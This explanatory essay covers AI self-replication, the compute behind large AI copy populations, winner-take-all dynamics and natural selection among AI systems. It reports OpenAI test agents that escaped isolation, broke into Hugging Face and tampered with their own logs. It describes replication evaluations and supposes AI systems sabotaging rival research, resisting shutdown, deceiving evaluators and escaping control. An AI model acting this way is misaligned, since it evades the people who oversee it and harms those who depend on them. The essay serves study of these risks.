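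Hutter imagines a society of programs inside a computer of fixed power. The programs can duplicate things easily, but they cannot build a faster computer from the inside. Once the computer is at full capacity, running ten times as many copies slows each one to a tenth of its speed. The population can then do more total work only if each copy needs less computation for the same work.

### What one developer's chips could run

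In a supplement to their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers a single developer's chips could replace. They divide the number of tokens the developer can generate in a day by the number a model needs for one day of a researcher's work. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. Models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens on a set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours. This gives an estimate of 20 million researchers.

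Chan and colleagues allow for the second number being ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The last row of the table is outside that range.

| Tokens needed for one researcher's day | Equivalent number of researchers |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 million |
| 500,000 | 20 million |
| 5 million | 2 million |
| 50 million | 200,000 |

The calculation assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also devotes all of OpenAI's capacity for running models to research, leaving none for customers. And an eight-hour run may not contain a day's worth of expert work. The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), which estimates that OpenAI could deploy tens of millions of digital workers, but only for a narrow set of tasks.

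Actual use is far lower. In August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for about three workdays per workday of human labour. Since leading companies employ thousands of researchers, this suggests that thousands or tens of thousands of agents run at a time. The estimate of millions is for how many expert-level systems the chips could run if such systems existed. Even 200,000 of these systems would outnumber the human researchers at any AI company many times over.

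### How fast the population could grow

Li estimated for Epoch AI in November 2026, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Raw computing power measures arithmetic operations per second, but an agent also has to move a lot of data through memory for each token it produces. The capacity to run models can therefore grow much faster than raw computing power, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief*.

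| Years from now | Copies if capacity grows 4.6-fold a year | Copies if it grows 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 | 4.6 million | 2.6 million |
| 2 | 21 million | 6.8 million |
| 3 | 97 million | 18 million |

Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow, probably because the extra growth came largely from newer chips replacing older ones, a gain that fades once most chips are new. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. Nvidia recently began shipping the next generation, Rubin, so another jump may follow.

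Growth in the supply of AI chips has also slowed, with the computing power of chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between chip generations. Large data centres take about two years to build. A single developer's computing power can still grow faster than the total supply if the developer buys a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists Anthropic's spending on compute as growing fourfold a year.

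Better software adds to this growth. The price of reaching a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, according to figures Chan and colleagues cite. Part of that decline came from cheaper hardware. If the number of copies rose at those rates, it would increase a hundredfold in about eight months to two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. In practice, developers often spend the savings on larger models or longer reasoning, which leaves fewer but more capable agents.

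Li and Bye estimate how many AI agents the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. They start from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits chip production. With the most capable models, the chips could supply as many hours of work each week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so this amounts to about 33 million to 170 million agents. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

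It is less certain that anyone would pay for so many agents. If only a fifth of the computing power served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Li and Bye therefore consider a glut possible. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, which would make a shortage more likely. Both could be true if prices fall, because customers may find many more uses for cheaper agents while each agent earns less.

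### Copying without human help

Almost all of this copying happens because people want it. A company starts more sessions when demand rises, and an agent that launches helpers usually runs them on chips its operator provides and pays for. Self-replication in a stricter sense means a model gets its own weights running on other hardware and keeps them running without its operator's help.

Making a working copy of an AI system is easier than finding new hardware for it, paying for that hardware and keeping the copy in operation. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University told two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, to copy themselves on a computer that already held those files. One succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, called RepliBench, examined the harder steps separately. The best models passed many of these tests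 but had trouble with others, such as identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. By the end of 2025, the institute reported success rates of about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023, but still thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

Models have improved greatly since then, so these results may understate what current ones can do. The results also measure ability rather than inclination, because the researchers told the models what to do.

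In 2026, OpenAI agents showed some of the relevant behaviour without such an instruction. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 internal agents to cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. A model would need some of the same skills to copy itself elsewhere. But OpenAI had started all 1,200 agents, so the incident is evidence about escaping controls more than about reproduction. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developers' infrastructure and form networks that are hard to contain.

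A model with public weights could copy itself without first stealing them. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity skills by six or seven months. Escaped copies of any model would still be limited by hardware, because they would have to rent or hijack every chip they used, whereas a developer can assign a data centre to its own agents.

### Many copies and one greater mind

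A million copies give a developer a million times as many attempts, which helps most when someone can check the results. If each attempt at a problem independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand copies succeeds, and with ten thousand copies success is almost certain. But as in Tadepalli's model, extra copies don't help with a task that none of them can do.

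When nobody can check an answer, copies of an AI system can vote on it. If each copy has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority of 101 copies will be right about 98% of the time. But if each copy has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Copies with the same weights have learned the same misconceptions, so adding more copies can make a wrong answer look better supported.

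Running more copies of an AI system also helps little when each experiment depends on the previous result. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* finds that such limits could delay a technological singularity even after AI research is automated and millions of virtual researchers are at work.

Large groups also have to coordinate. A thousand copies form almost half a million pairs, too many for each copy to follow every other's findings, so someone has to divide the work and summarise the results. Human scientists face the same difficulty, yet together they have produced things that none of them could have produced alone. A well-organised population of AI systems might do the same. Its advantage would come from specialisation, checking and shared records, which a developer does not get just by running more copies.

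### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

A program depends on someone else to make the hardware it runs on. Von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build its own body too. The computer scientist Arthur Burks completed his work and published it in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Von Neumann's machine has four parts:

- a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it and a supply of components
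- a copier, which duplicates any description
- a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier in turn and places the new description in the new machine
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller

The machine's constructor first follows the description as instructions, and then its copier duplicates the description without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. Biologists later found that cells treat DNA in much the same way, following it to make proteins and duplicating it when they divide.

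Von Neumann noticed that a self-reproducing automaton's description of itself could also include plans for another machine, which the automaton would then build each time it copied itself. A self-reproducing factory could likewise make chips or solar panels as well as more factories. But a developer who copies a model's weights copies only the description, and the chips that run it have to come from elsewhere.

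Unlike a real factory, the automaton also did not have to obtain raw materials. Von Neumann first pictured it in a reservoir of ready-made components, and later in a mathematical grid of cells. In 1980 a NASA study addressed the practical problem with a design for a factory on the Moon that would weigh about 100 tons and build a copy of itself in a year, mostly from lunar soil. Some light but intricate parts, such as microchips, would still come from Earth. At that rate, one factory would become 1,024 in ten years, though each new factory would need its own shipment of those parts.

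### Robots that build robots

Nobody has built such a factory, but statistics on robot production give some idea of how fast one could expand. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates output and growth for five kinds of robot.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for annual output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
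| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The figure for humanoids is the least reliable guide, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers want them for research or publicity. In wartime and similar emergencies, the yearly growth factor for comparable goods has risen by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. An equally large surge in demand for robots could shorten the doubling time to 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for the more established kinds.

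These estimates assume that people run the factories. Robots that could replace those people would quickly remove one limit. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building and operating the factories would require at most about 160,000 workers. If one humanoid could do one worker's job, six days of output would replace them all. The worker count leaves out the much larger number of people who make components, mine metals and generate power.

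Components limit robot production more than assembly workers do. Robots need reducers, precise gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slower, stronger movement at a joint. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40. Current production of the two scarcest types would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think annual output of 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 million to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

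Factories also take time to build. Building one can take six to nine months in China but takes two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Growth depends on construction time and on how many new factories each existing one can equip. If each factory equips one more every nine months, the number of factories grows about 2.5-fold a year, and if each equips four more, it grows more than eightfold.

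Energy also limits how fast AI systems can multiply. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, an industry that put all its solar energy into making more panels could double its supply in about eight months. If half the energy went to robots, mines and data centres instead, doubling would take about 17 months. More efficient panels would shorten these times, but an industry cannot grow faster than its energy supply for long unless it uses less energy for each product.

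### Inward and outward explosions

Machines can gain computing power by making better use of the matter they have or by taking over more of it. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer. The process ends when the matter has turned into "computronium", the best computer physically possible for a given amount of material. In an outward explosion, machines turn more and more matter into computers of the same efficiency. This ends only when no matter is left within reach.

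Hutter observed in 2012 that computing was growing both through better performance per unit of matter and through more hardware, and it still is. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar, a rough stand-in for performance per unit of matter, has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. The total computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. On these figures, buying more hardware accounts for the remaining growth of roughly 1.7-fold a year.

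People outside an inward explosion could watch it without losing their own resources, but they would soon understand very little of it. Hutter notes that perfectly compressed data are indistinguishable from random noise, so if a society of programs compressed everything it stored, outsiders might be able to tell only that its hardware was warm and running.

An outward explosion is more dangerous to people than an inward one because it needs land, materials and energy that they use. A purely inward explosion would be hard to achieve in practice, because turning old chips into better ones takes factories and power stations, and a developer that can improve its chips has a strong incentive to buy more of them.

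## One dominant system or many rivals

Several developers could use AI to design better AI and buy more chips, but they would not all start at the same time. If small differences in timing grow during an explosion, one system could end up far ahead of the rest, but if the differences stay small, many systems would compete. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated which outcome to expect in blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

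### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky expected a single winner, an AI that would become far more intelligent than anything else around. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes his forecast of "a fast, local increase in capability", where "fast" meant weeks or hours.

Yudkowsky distinguished the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, beavers and bees, but very few of its products changed how natural selection works. The few that did, such as sexual reproduction, were turning points in the history of life. Human science has likewise left the brain much as it was, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own code would improve the process that improves it. Yudkowsky compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the labourer's speed is constant, the distance covered grows linearly, but if the speed is proportional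 to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He expected an AI's progress to be flat below some threshold of ability and explosive above it. The first system to cross the threshold could then be too far ahead to catch by the time a second one crossed it.

Hanson asked how this differed from the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, which develops tools that help improve one another and keeps the main improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build rapidly improving tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because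 most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because a computer mouse makes a programmer's work easier without improving the programmer's brain.

Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads grow when winning once makes it easier to win again, when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when the first to arrive can easily seize a resource. They shrink when competitors can copy one another, need one another's products, or can each find a niche. The present form of life seems to have eliminated every alternative on Earth, whereas the gains from farming and industry were less concentrated, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily in those cases. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added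 other conditions, including how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself.

AI development has so far looked more like Hanson's picture, with several large companies and a wide research community contributing. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the local scenario, in which one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. By contrast, Chan and colleagues report that today's leading developers are deploying more capital, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. However, a company that already owns a large share of the world's AI chips needs a smaller technical advantage to dominate. Yudkowsky's prediction also concerns what happens once AI does most of the improving, which nobody has yet observed.

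### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's software is always 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If growth accelerates, that ratio increases even though the lag is still three months.

In the earlier worked case where r, the returns to research effort, is 1.5, the growth equation reaches infinity after about 38 months. When the leader is m months from that limit, its advantage is:

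leader's efficiency / rival's efficiency = ((m + 3) / m)^4

The exponent is 1/(λ − β), which is 4 when λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5.

| Months until the leader reaches the limit | Leader's software efficiency as a multiple of its rival's |
|---|---|
| 38 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 1 | 256 |

When r is 0.8, the lead shrinks instead, and after ten years it is worth a factor of only 1.16.

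The largest multiples in the table are unrealistic because real growth cannot reach infinity, but a lead can still become very large when growth stays finite. If each cycle has a minimum length and software efficiency eventually doubles every half month, a three-month lead equals six doublings, or a factor of 64. The lead then stays at a factor of 64 until growth slows.

More computing power can outweigh a head start. In the accelerating case, a rival that starts from the same software three months later can stop the gap from widening if it has 12% more compute than the leader. With any more than that, it overtakes the leader before the limit.

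Ord warns that self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Chan and colleagues give the example of a state that turns a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Rivals who foresee this might threaten or attack the leader while they still can, so the prospect of a decisive lead could be dangerous even if nobody achieves one.

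Software that is 16 times as efficient gives its owner 16 times as many AI workers on the same chips, but not necessarily 16 times as much power. Yudkowsky imagines an AI turning a lead in intelligence into physical power within days. It emails DNA sequences to online laboratories, some of which promise delivery in 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. Without such a shortcut, the leader has to build ordinary factories, which gives its rivals more time to catch up.

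### Copying, theft and ceilings

Rivals can catch up by learning what the leader has discovered. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and a competitor can train its own model on a better model's answers. Theft is even faster, because a thief who copies the weights gets a working system immediately, though improving it takes expertise.

If every idea leaks within three months, a competent rival can stay within about three months of the leader. But in an accelerating explosion, a three-month lead gives a growing advantage. In the case above, holding that advantage at a factor of 1.4 would require ideas to leak within about 16 days when the leader is six months from the limit, and within about eight days when it is three months away. Leaks that are fast enough to keep competition close today might therefore be too slow during an explosion.

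Open-weight models give some idea of how far capability has spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

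The measured lag depends on the test. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private tests may be a better guide, since developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. During an explosion, a company could keep its best systems to itself, and the gap between public models would then be a poor measure of its real lead.

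A shared ceiling on capability would eventually close the gap between the leader and its rivals. If growth follows a logistic curve with an initial doubling time of six months, a rival three months behind is at 41% of the ceiling when the leader is at 50%, and at 98.6% when the leader reaches 99%. This helps the rival only if both face the same ceiling and the leader does not first use its advantage to cripple competitors. A leader with a fundamentally better design might have a higher ceiling and stay ahead permanently.

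Spreading capabilities may help preserve checks on power, but it also gives more actors dangerous abilities. Chan and colleagues add that progress in fields where defence has the advantage could make conflict less likely.

### A society of minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026) that the idea of a single enormous mind is almost certainly wrong. They regard intelligence as a property of groups. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member could. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding their effect on the economy. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents,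 and eventually trillions, so that intelligence grows "like a city".

As part of their evidence, they report that individual reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems in something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct one another. Experiments that strengthened this pattern indicated that it helps explain the models' accuracy. Training that rewarded only accuracy also produced more of this debate, although nobody had designed the models to do it.

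This is evidence that good reasoning benefits from disagreement, but it has little bearing on whether power will be widely shared. The debate takes place within one model, which one company may control. A million agents working for one developer could be a society in Evans and colleagues' sense and still give that developer the overwhelming lead that Yudkowsky predicted.

One proposal is that AI systems should check one another, as branches of government do. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm. This could work well among systems of similar ability, but it would be much harder if the company's system were several generations ahead of the department's.

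### Would a machine build its own replacement?

People usually assume that an AI system able to improve itself would do so. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the standard reason that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. The legal scholar Peter Salib disagrees. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable successor threatens its creator for the same reasons that powerful AI threatens people. The successor might have conflicting goals, compete for the same resources and resist being switched off. The argument requires only that machines behave as if they were pursuing goals, not that they have real fears or desires.

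An AI might try to avoid the danger by training its successor with the same rewards that shaped its own behaviour. Salib replies that training can produce goals that differ from what it rewards. Suppose a machine rewarded for making paper clips learns to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips but competes with the original for metal.

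Researchers have seen the same effect on a small scale. They rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. A machine also couldn't simply copy its real goals into a new design, because those goals are spread across billions of weights in a form nobody yet knows how to read.

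A system would not solve the problem by modifying itself either. Salib points out that once its goals had changed, it would want to keep the new ones.

Salib expects AI systems to become able first to recognise this danger, then to build better systems, and only later to align those systems, meaning make them pursue the intended goals. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at roughly human level, at least if AI systems have any say. So far they have had very little say; researchers assigned Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for Opus 4.8, for example. Such cases do not test what a system would do if it were free to refuse, but they show that people can keep the process going without a machine choosing to do so.

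One reply to Salib is that a machine can make exact copies of itself with the same goals. But if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy will try to bend the metal itself. Salib thinks such goals are likely because training usually rewards a system for its own results. Moving to faster hardware is safer for a system's goals because it leaves the weights unchanged, although Salib suggests that a much faster system might still develop new priorities. Even if no system aimed to build a more intelligent successor, AI systems could become far more numerous and much faster.

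Competition could also force a reluctant machine to keep improving itself. Salib thinks AI systems might agree to stop more easily than people would, because they could show one another their code and because only a few systems would be able to improve themselves at first. Human developers would still be working on better models, so Salib suggests that the machines might sabotage that research. This might prevent an intelligence explosion, but people would already have lost control of the machines. Without sabotage or an agreement, a system with a three-month lead could pause for only about three months before a rival caught up, while a system much further ahead could wait much longer.

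The machine might also solve alignment, which would remove its reason to wait. Salib thinks the problem is about as hard for machines as for people, so people would have a real chance of solving it first. This is less reassuring if one developer's chips could run millions of expert-level researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate. If people direct that research, they might benefit from the solution too, but they would need a way to check that it works.

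Salib's argument applies only to machines that care about preserving their goals. If some do not, they can keep building successors while the others hold back, and later generations will come mostly from the machines that kept building.

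## Natural selection among AI systems

The tendency to keep building successors can spread among machines even if none of them intends it to. This is an example of selection, in which inherited traits that lead to more copies become more common. Selection doesn't require genes, and several researchers expect it to shape AI.

### Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: members of a population differ, their descendants resemble them, and some variants leave more descendants than others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all three.

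Variation arises when companies adapt a general model to their own purposes. One company might instruct its agent never to break the law, while another might tell its agent only to avoid getting caught. Running a thousand sessions of one model with identical instructions increases the population but adds no variation.

AI systems can inherit traits from earlier systems in several ways. Developers modify an older model's weights, train a new model on text that an older one wrote, or reuse the same data and methods. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add to this list the prompts, stored memories, tools and adapters (small sets of extra weights) that one version of an agent can pass to the next. AI systems can also pass on what they have learned, which organisms mostly cannot do through their genes.

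Unequal reproduction means that some systems run on more chips, win more customers or attract more imitators. This is selection for a trait only if the trait causes the difference. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer stayed in use for years mainly because of Microsoft's monopoly rather than the browser's quality, but users eventually left because it failed on too many websites. Microsoft's replacement uses the same underlying technology as its rival, Google Chrome.

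### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose 1% of AI systems carry an inherited trait that gives them 10% more copies per generation than the rest. The ratio of carriers to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, so after t generations:

carriers / others = (1/99) × 1.1^t

The ratio reaches 1 after about 48 generations, when carriers make up half the population. After another 48 they make up 99%.

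| Extra copies per generation | Generations to go from 1% to half | Time if a generation lasts a month | Time if a generation lasts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 38 years | 9 years |
| 10% | 48 | 4 years | 11 months |
| 50% | 11 | 11 months | 11 weeks |

The time a trait needs to spread grows slowly as its starting share shrinks. With a 10% advantage, a trait that only one system in a million carries needs about 145 generations to reach half of all systems, three times as many as a trait that starts at 1%.

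Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses as a starting point:

change in average z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + average change in z from parent to descendant

Here z is the trait (1 for carriers, 0 for others), f is the number of copies a system leaves, and f̄ is the average of f. The covariance is positive when carriers leave more copies than average. In the example, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the carriers' share in the first generation, but 2.4 points once they are half the population. The last term, which averages over the systems that reproduce, accounts for any change in the trait between a system and its copies.

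That last term can cancel the first. Suppose developers retrain some of the carriers' descendants in every generation to remove the trait. If they retrain one in ten, each carrier leaves 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, new carriers for every copy that another system leaves, and the trait slowly disappears. If they retrain only one in twenty, the trait rises to 45% of the population and stays there. The break-even point is one in eleven. For a trait that doubles the number of copies, they would have to retrain more than half.

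The length of a generation depends on what the systems inherit. Hendrycks imagines millions or billions of AI generations within a human lifetime. A billion generations in 80 years would last about 2.5 seconds each, which is plausible for an agent that edits its own prompt but not for a model that takes months to train. Selection could therefore act quickly on prompts, memories and code while the underlying models changed much more slowly.

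### Hutter's society of competing agents

Hutter applied this reasoning to a society of intelligent programs that share limited computing power. People might give the first programs various goals, but would eventually lose control as the programs built others. Programs with the goal of acquiring resources would tend to get more of them and spread, until they made up most of the society. Adding computers would not end the competition, because the growing population would soon use all the added computing power.

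A program with some other goal, such as proving theorems, also has a reason to gather computing power, but it eventually spends some of that power on theorems. If two programs start with equal resources and double whatever they reinvest in each generation, but one first spends 10% of its resources on theorems, that program grows 1.8-fold per generation while the other grows twofold. After 20 generations, the program that reinvests everything has about eight times as much.

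Hutter does not expect constant violence, because programs would limit their hostility when fighting would leave them worse off than trading, much as modern weapons have made most wars a loss for both sides. He allows for two exceptions, a society under a single powerful government and a world with only one individual.

His argument assumes that programs obtain resources by pursuing them. At present, people allocate computer chips, and a program can gain more of them by being useful than by trying to take them. Whether selection would still favour acquisitive programs depends on how well people can distinguish them from useful ones.

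### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks thinks that people will distinguish between AI systems poorly and under pressure. He argues that competition among companies and states may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here describes the effect of behaviour and implies no motive. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest saves itself the work of raising the chicks, but bears the other bird no ill will.

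An agent that may break the law whenever it can escape detection has more options than a law-abiding one. An agent that a power grid depends on is harder to switch off than a dispensable one, so it lasts longer. A model can spread as effectively by appearing useful as by being useful, because people who rate its answers reward those that match what they already believe. Hendrycks does not assume that developers would want any of these traits. In his account, companies would adopt whichever agents performed best, drop human checks after months without a visible error, and copy what worked for their rivals. A careful developer could not prevent this alone, because the agents that spread would come from other developers.

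Selection also produces cooperation in nature, mainly among relatives and among animals that can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would protect people. Humans are not related to AI systems, and a machine that surpassed them at everything might need few favours from them. Copies of the same system are close relatives, however, so kinship could help them cooperate with one another.

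Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety and cites the history of the field as evidence. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Developers later gave up that transparency for neural networks, which perform far better but are much harder to understand. This shows that developers will sacrifice one safety property for performance, but not that the resulting systems are selfish.

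The weakest step in the argument is the inference that agents with more options will leave more copies. An agent that breaks the law can expose its owner to fines and drive away customers, and by the arithmetic above, catching and correcting one such agent in eleven per generation would cancel a 10% advantage. Similarly, fraud persists among companies but has not become universal. Hendrycks's conclusion is more plausible for traits that are both profitable and hard to detect.

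### Breeding and open competition

In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In their ecosystem scenario, systems compete in an open environment that nobody controls, and those that copy themselves persist.

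They also expect machines to be able to improve without waiting for chance mutations. Stuff explains that a language model could identify a missing function that it needed to survive, find code that performed it and add that code to itself. Bacteria do something similar when they take up genes from other species. Machines could be dangerous without surpassing people at every task. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports the concern that an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert energy and computing power that people need.

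Breeding is safer than open competition, but it can still fail. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out that breeders can judge very complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. A system that fails dangerously in one task out of 100,000 would get through a 10,000-task test without failing about 90% of the time, but would fail about ten times a day if it performed a million tasks daily. Breeders also face a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily they can control it.

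Breeding could turn into open competition if AI systems gained influence over people through deception and used it to become able to reproduce with inherited variation. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other computers to make the copies. They acknowledge that these abilities did not arise through evolution.

### Domestic animals and feral ones

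Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but think this implies very little because the conditions are minimal. They use a scheme from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that places cases of evolution on a scale from marginal to fully Darwinian. In fully Darwinian cases, variation consists mostly of small, undirected changes, and each individual inherits its traits from one or two parents. AI engineers, however, make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from many sources at once. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection becomes less effective when lineages mix this much and intelligent designers direct the changes.

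Tangled descent may matter less than they suggest. Bacteria exchange genes across species, which has helped antibiotic resistance spread. Code or an adapter could similarly pass between many families of models, and selection could then act on these parts even if no whole model had a clear line of descent.

Their more important point is that the result of selection depends on who does the selecting. Dogs have gone through thousands of years of harsh selection without becoming more dangerous to people, because breeders killed the aggressive ones or kept them from reproducing. Competition among AI products could likewise favour obedience if buyers want it. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* adds that some breeders have selected pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression towards other animals, so domestication produces whatever the breeder prefers. An army, for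 example, might prefer an AI system that few other people would want.

In a July 2026 *PNAS* commentary, Boudry argued that *Evolvable AI* overstates how close the danger is. Developers do use cycles of variation and selection to improve prompts and models, but in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Boudry calls this domestication because people choose the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage. Breeders have long judged by behaviour alone, and Boudry notes in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders succeeded for millennia without knowing any genetics. The comparison with dog breeding would fail for an AI system that could recognise a test and behave differently during it.

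According to Boudry, a language model that misleads someone is not deceptive in the biological sense, because its spread does not depend on whether it succeeds. Heylighen (2026) similarly argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models have no drive to survive. Selection gave organisms this drive because those without it died out, whereas language models produce answers to serve people's purposes. Both arguments apply to systems that people keep because they are useful. Neither would apply if some systems outlasted others by obtaining their own hardware or misleading the people who decide which models to keep.

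### When domestication would end

Biologists call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, Human Progress considers house cats only partly domesticated, because most roam and choose their own mates. The 2019 review *Getting Back to Nature* explains that many domesticated animals and plants have gone feral, even though domestication often makes them less fit for life in the wild.

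An AI system could go feral by escaping, but escape alone is not enough. Rana and Singh list five properties to look for in an agent and the software around it:

- It can create new instances of itself without human help.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later instances.
- Something produces new variants, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Some variants do better than others, whether the pressure comes from benchmarks, customers or attempts to remove them.
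- It has access to resources such as cloud computing, web browsers or robots.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had access to outside resources, but OpenAI had started every one of them. An escaped population would also have to replace the copies it lost. If each copy could start two more, but operators shut down 60% of copies before they reproduced, each would leave 0.8 successors on average and the population would die out. If operators shut down only 40%, the population would grow by 20% each generation.

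Domestication could also end without any escape. A company might let one AI system decide which others to buy, train or retire, with a manager approving every choice without reading it. People would still own the chips, but they would no longer set the criteria for which systems reproduce. This seems more likely than escape in the near term, because it requires no break-in and saves money at each step.

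### Harris's tree of programs

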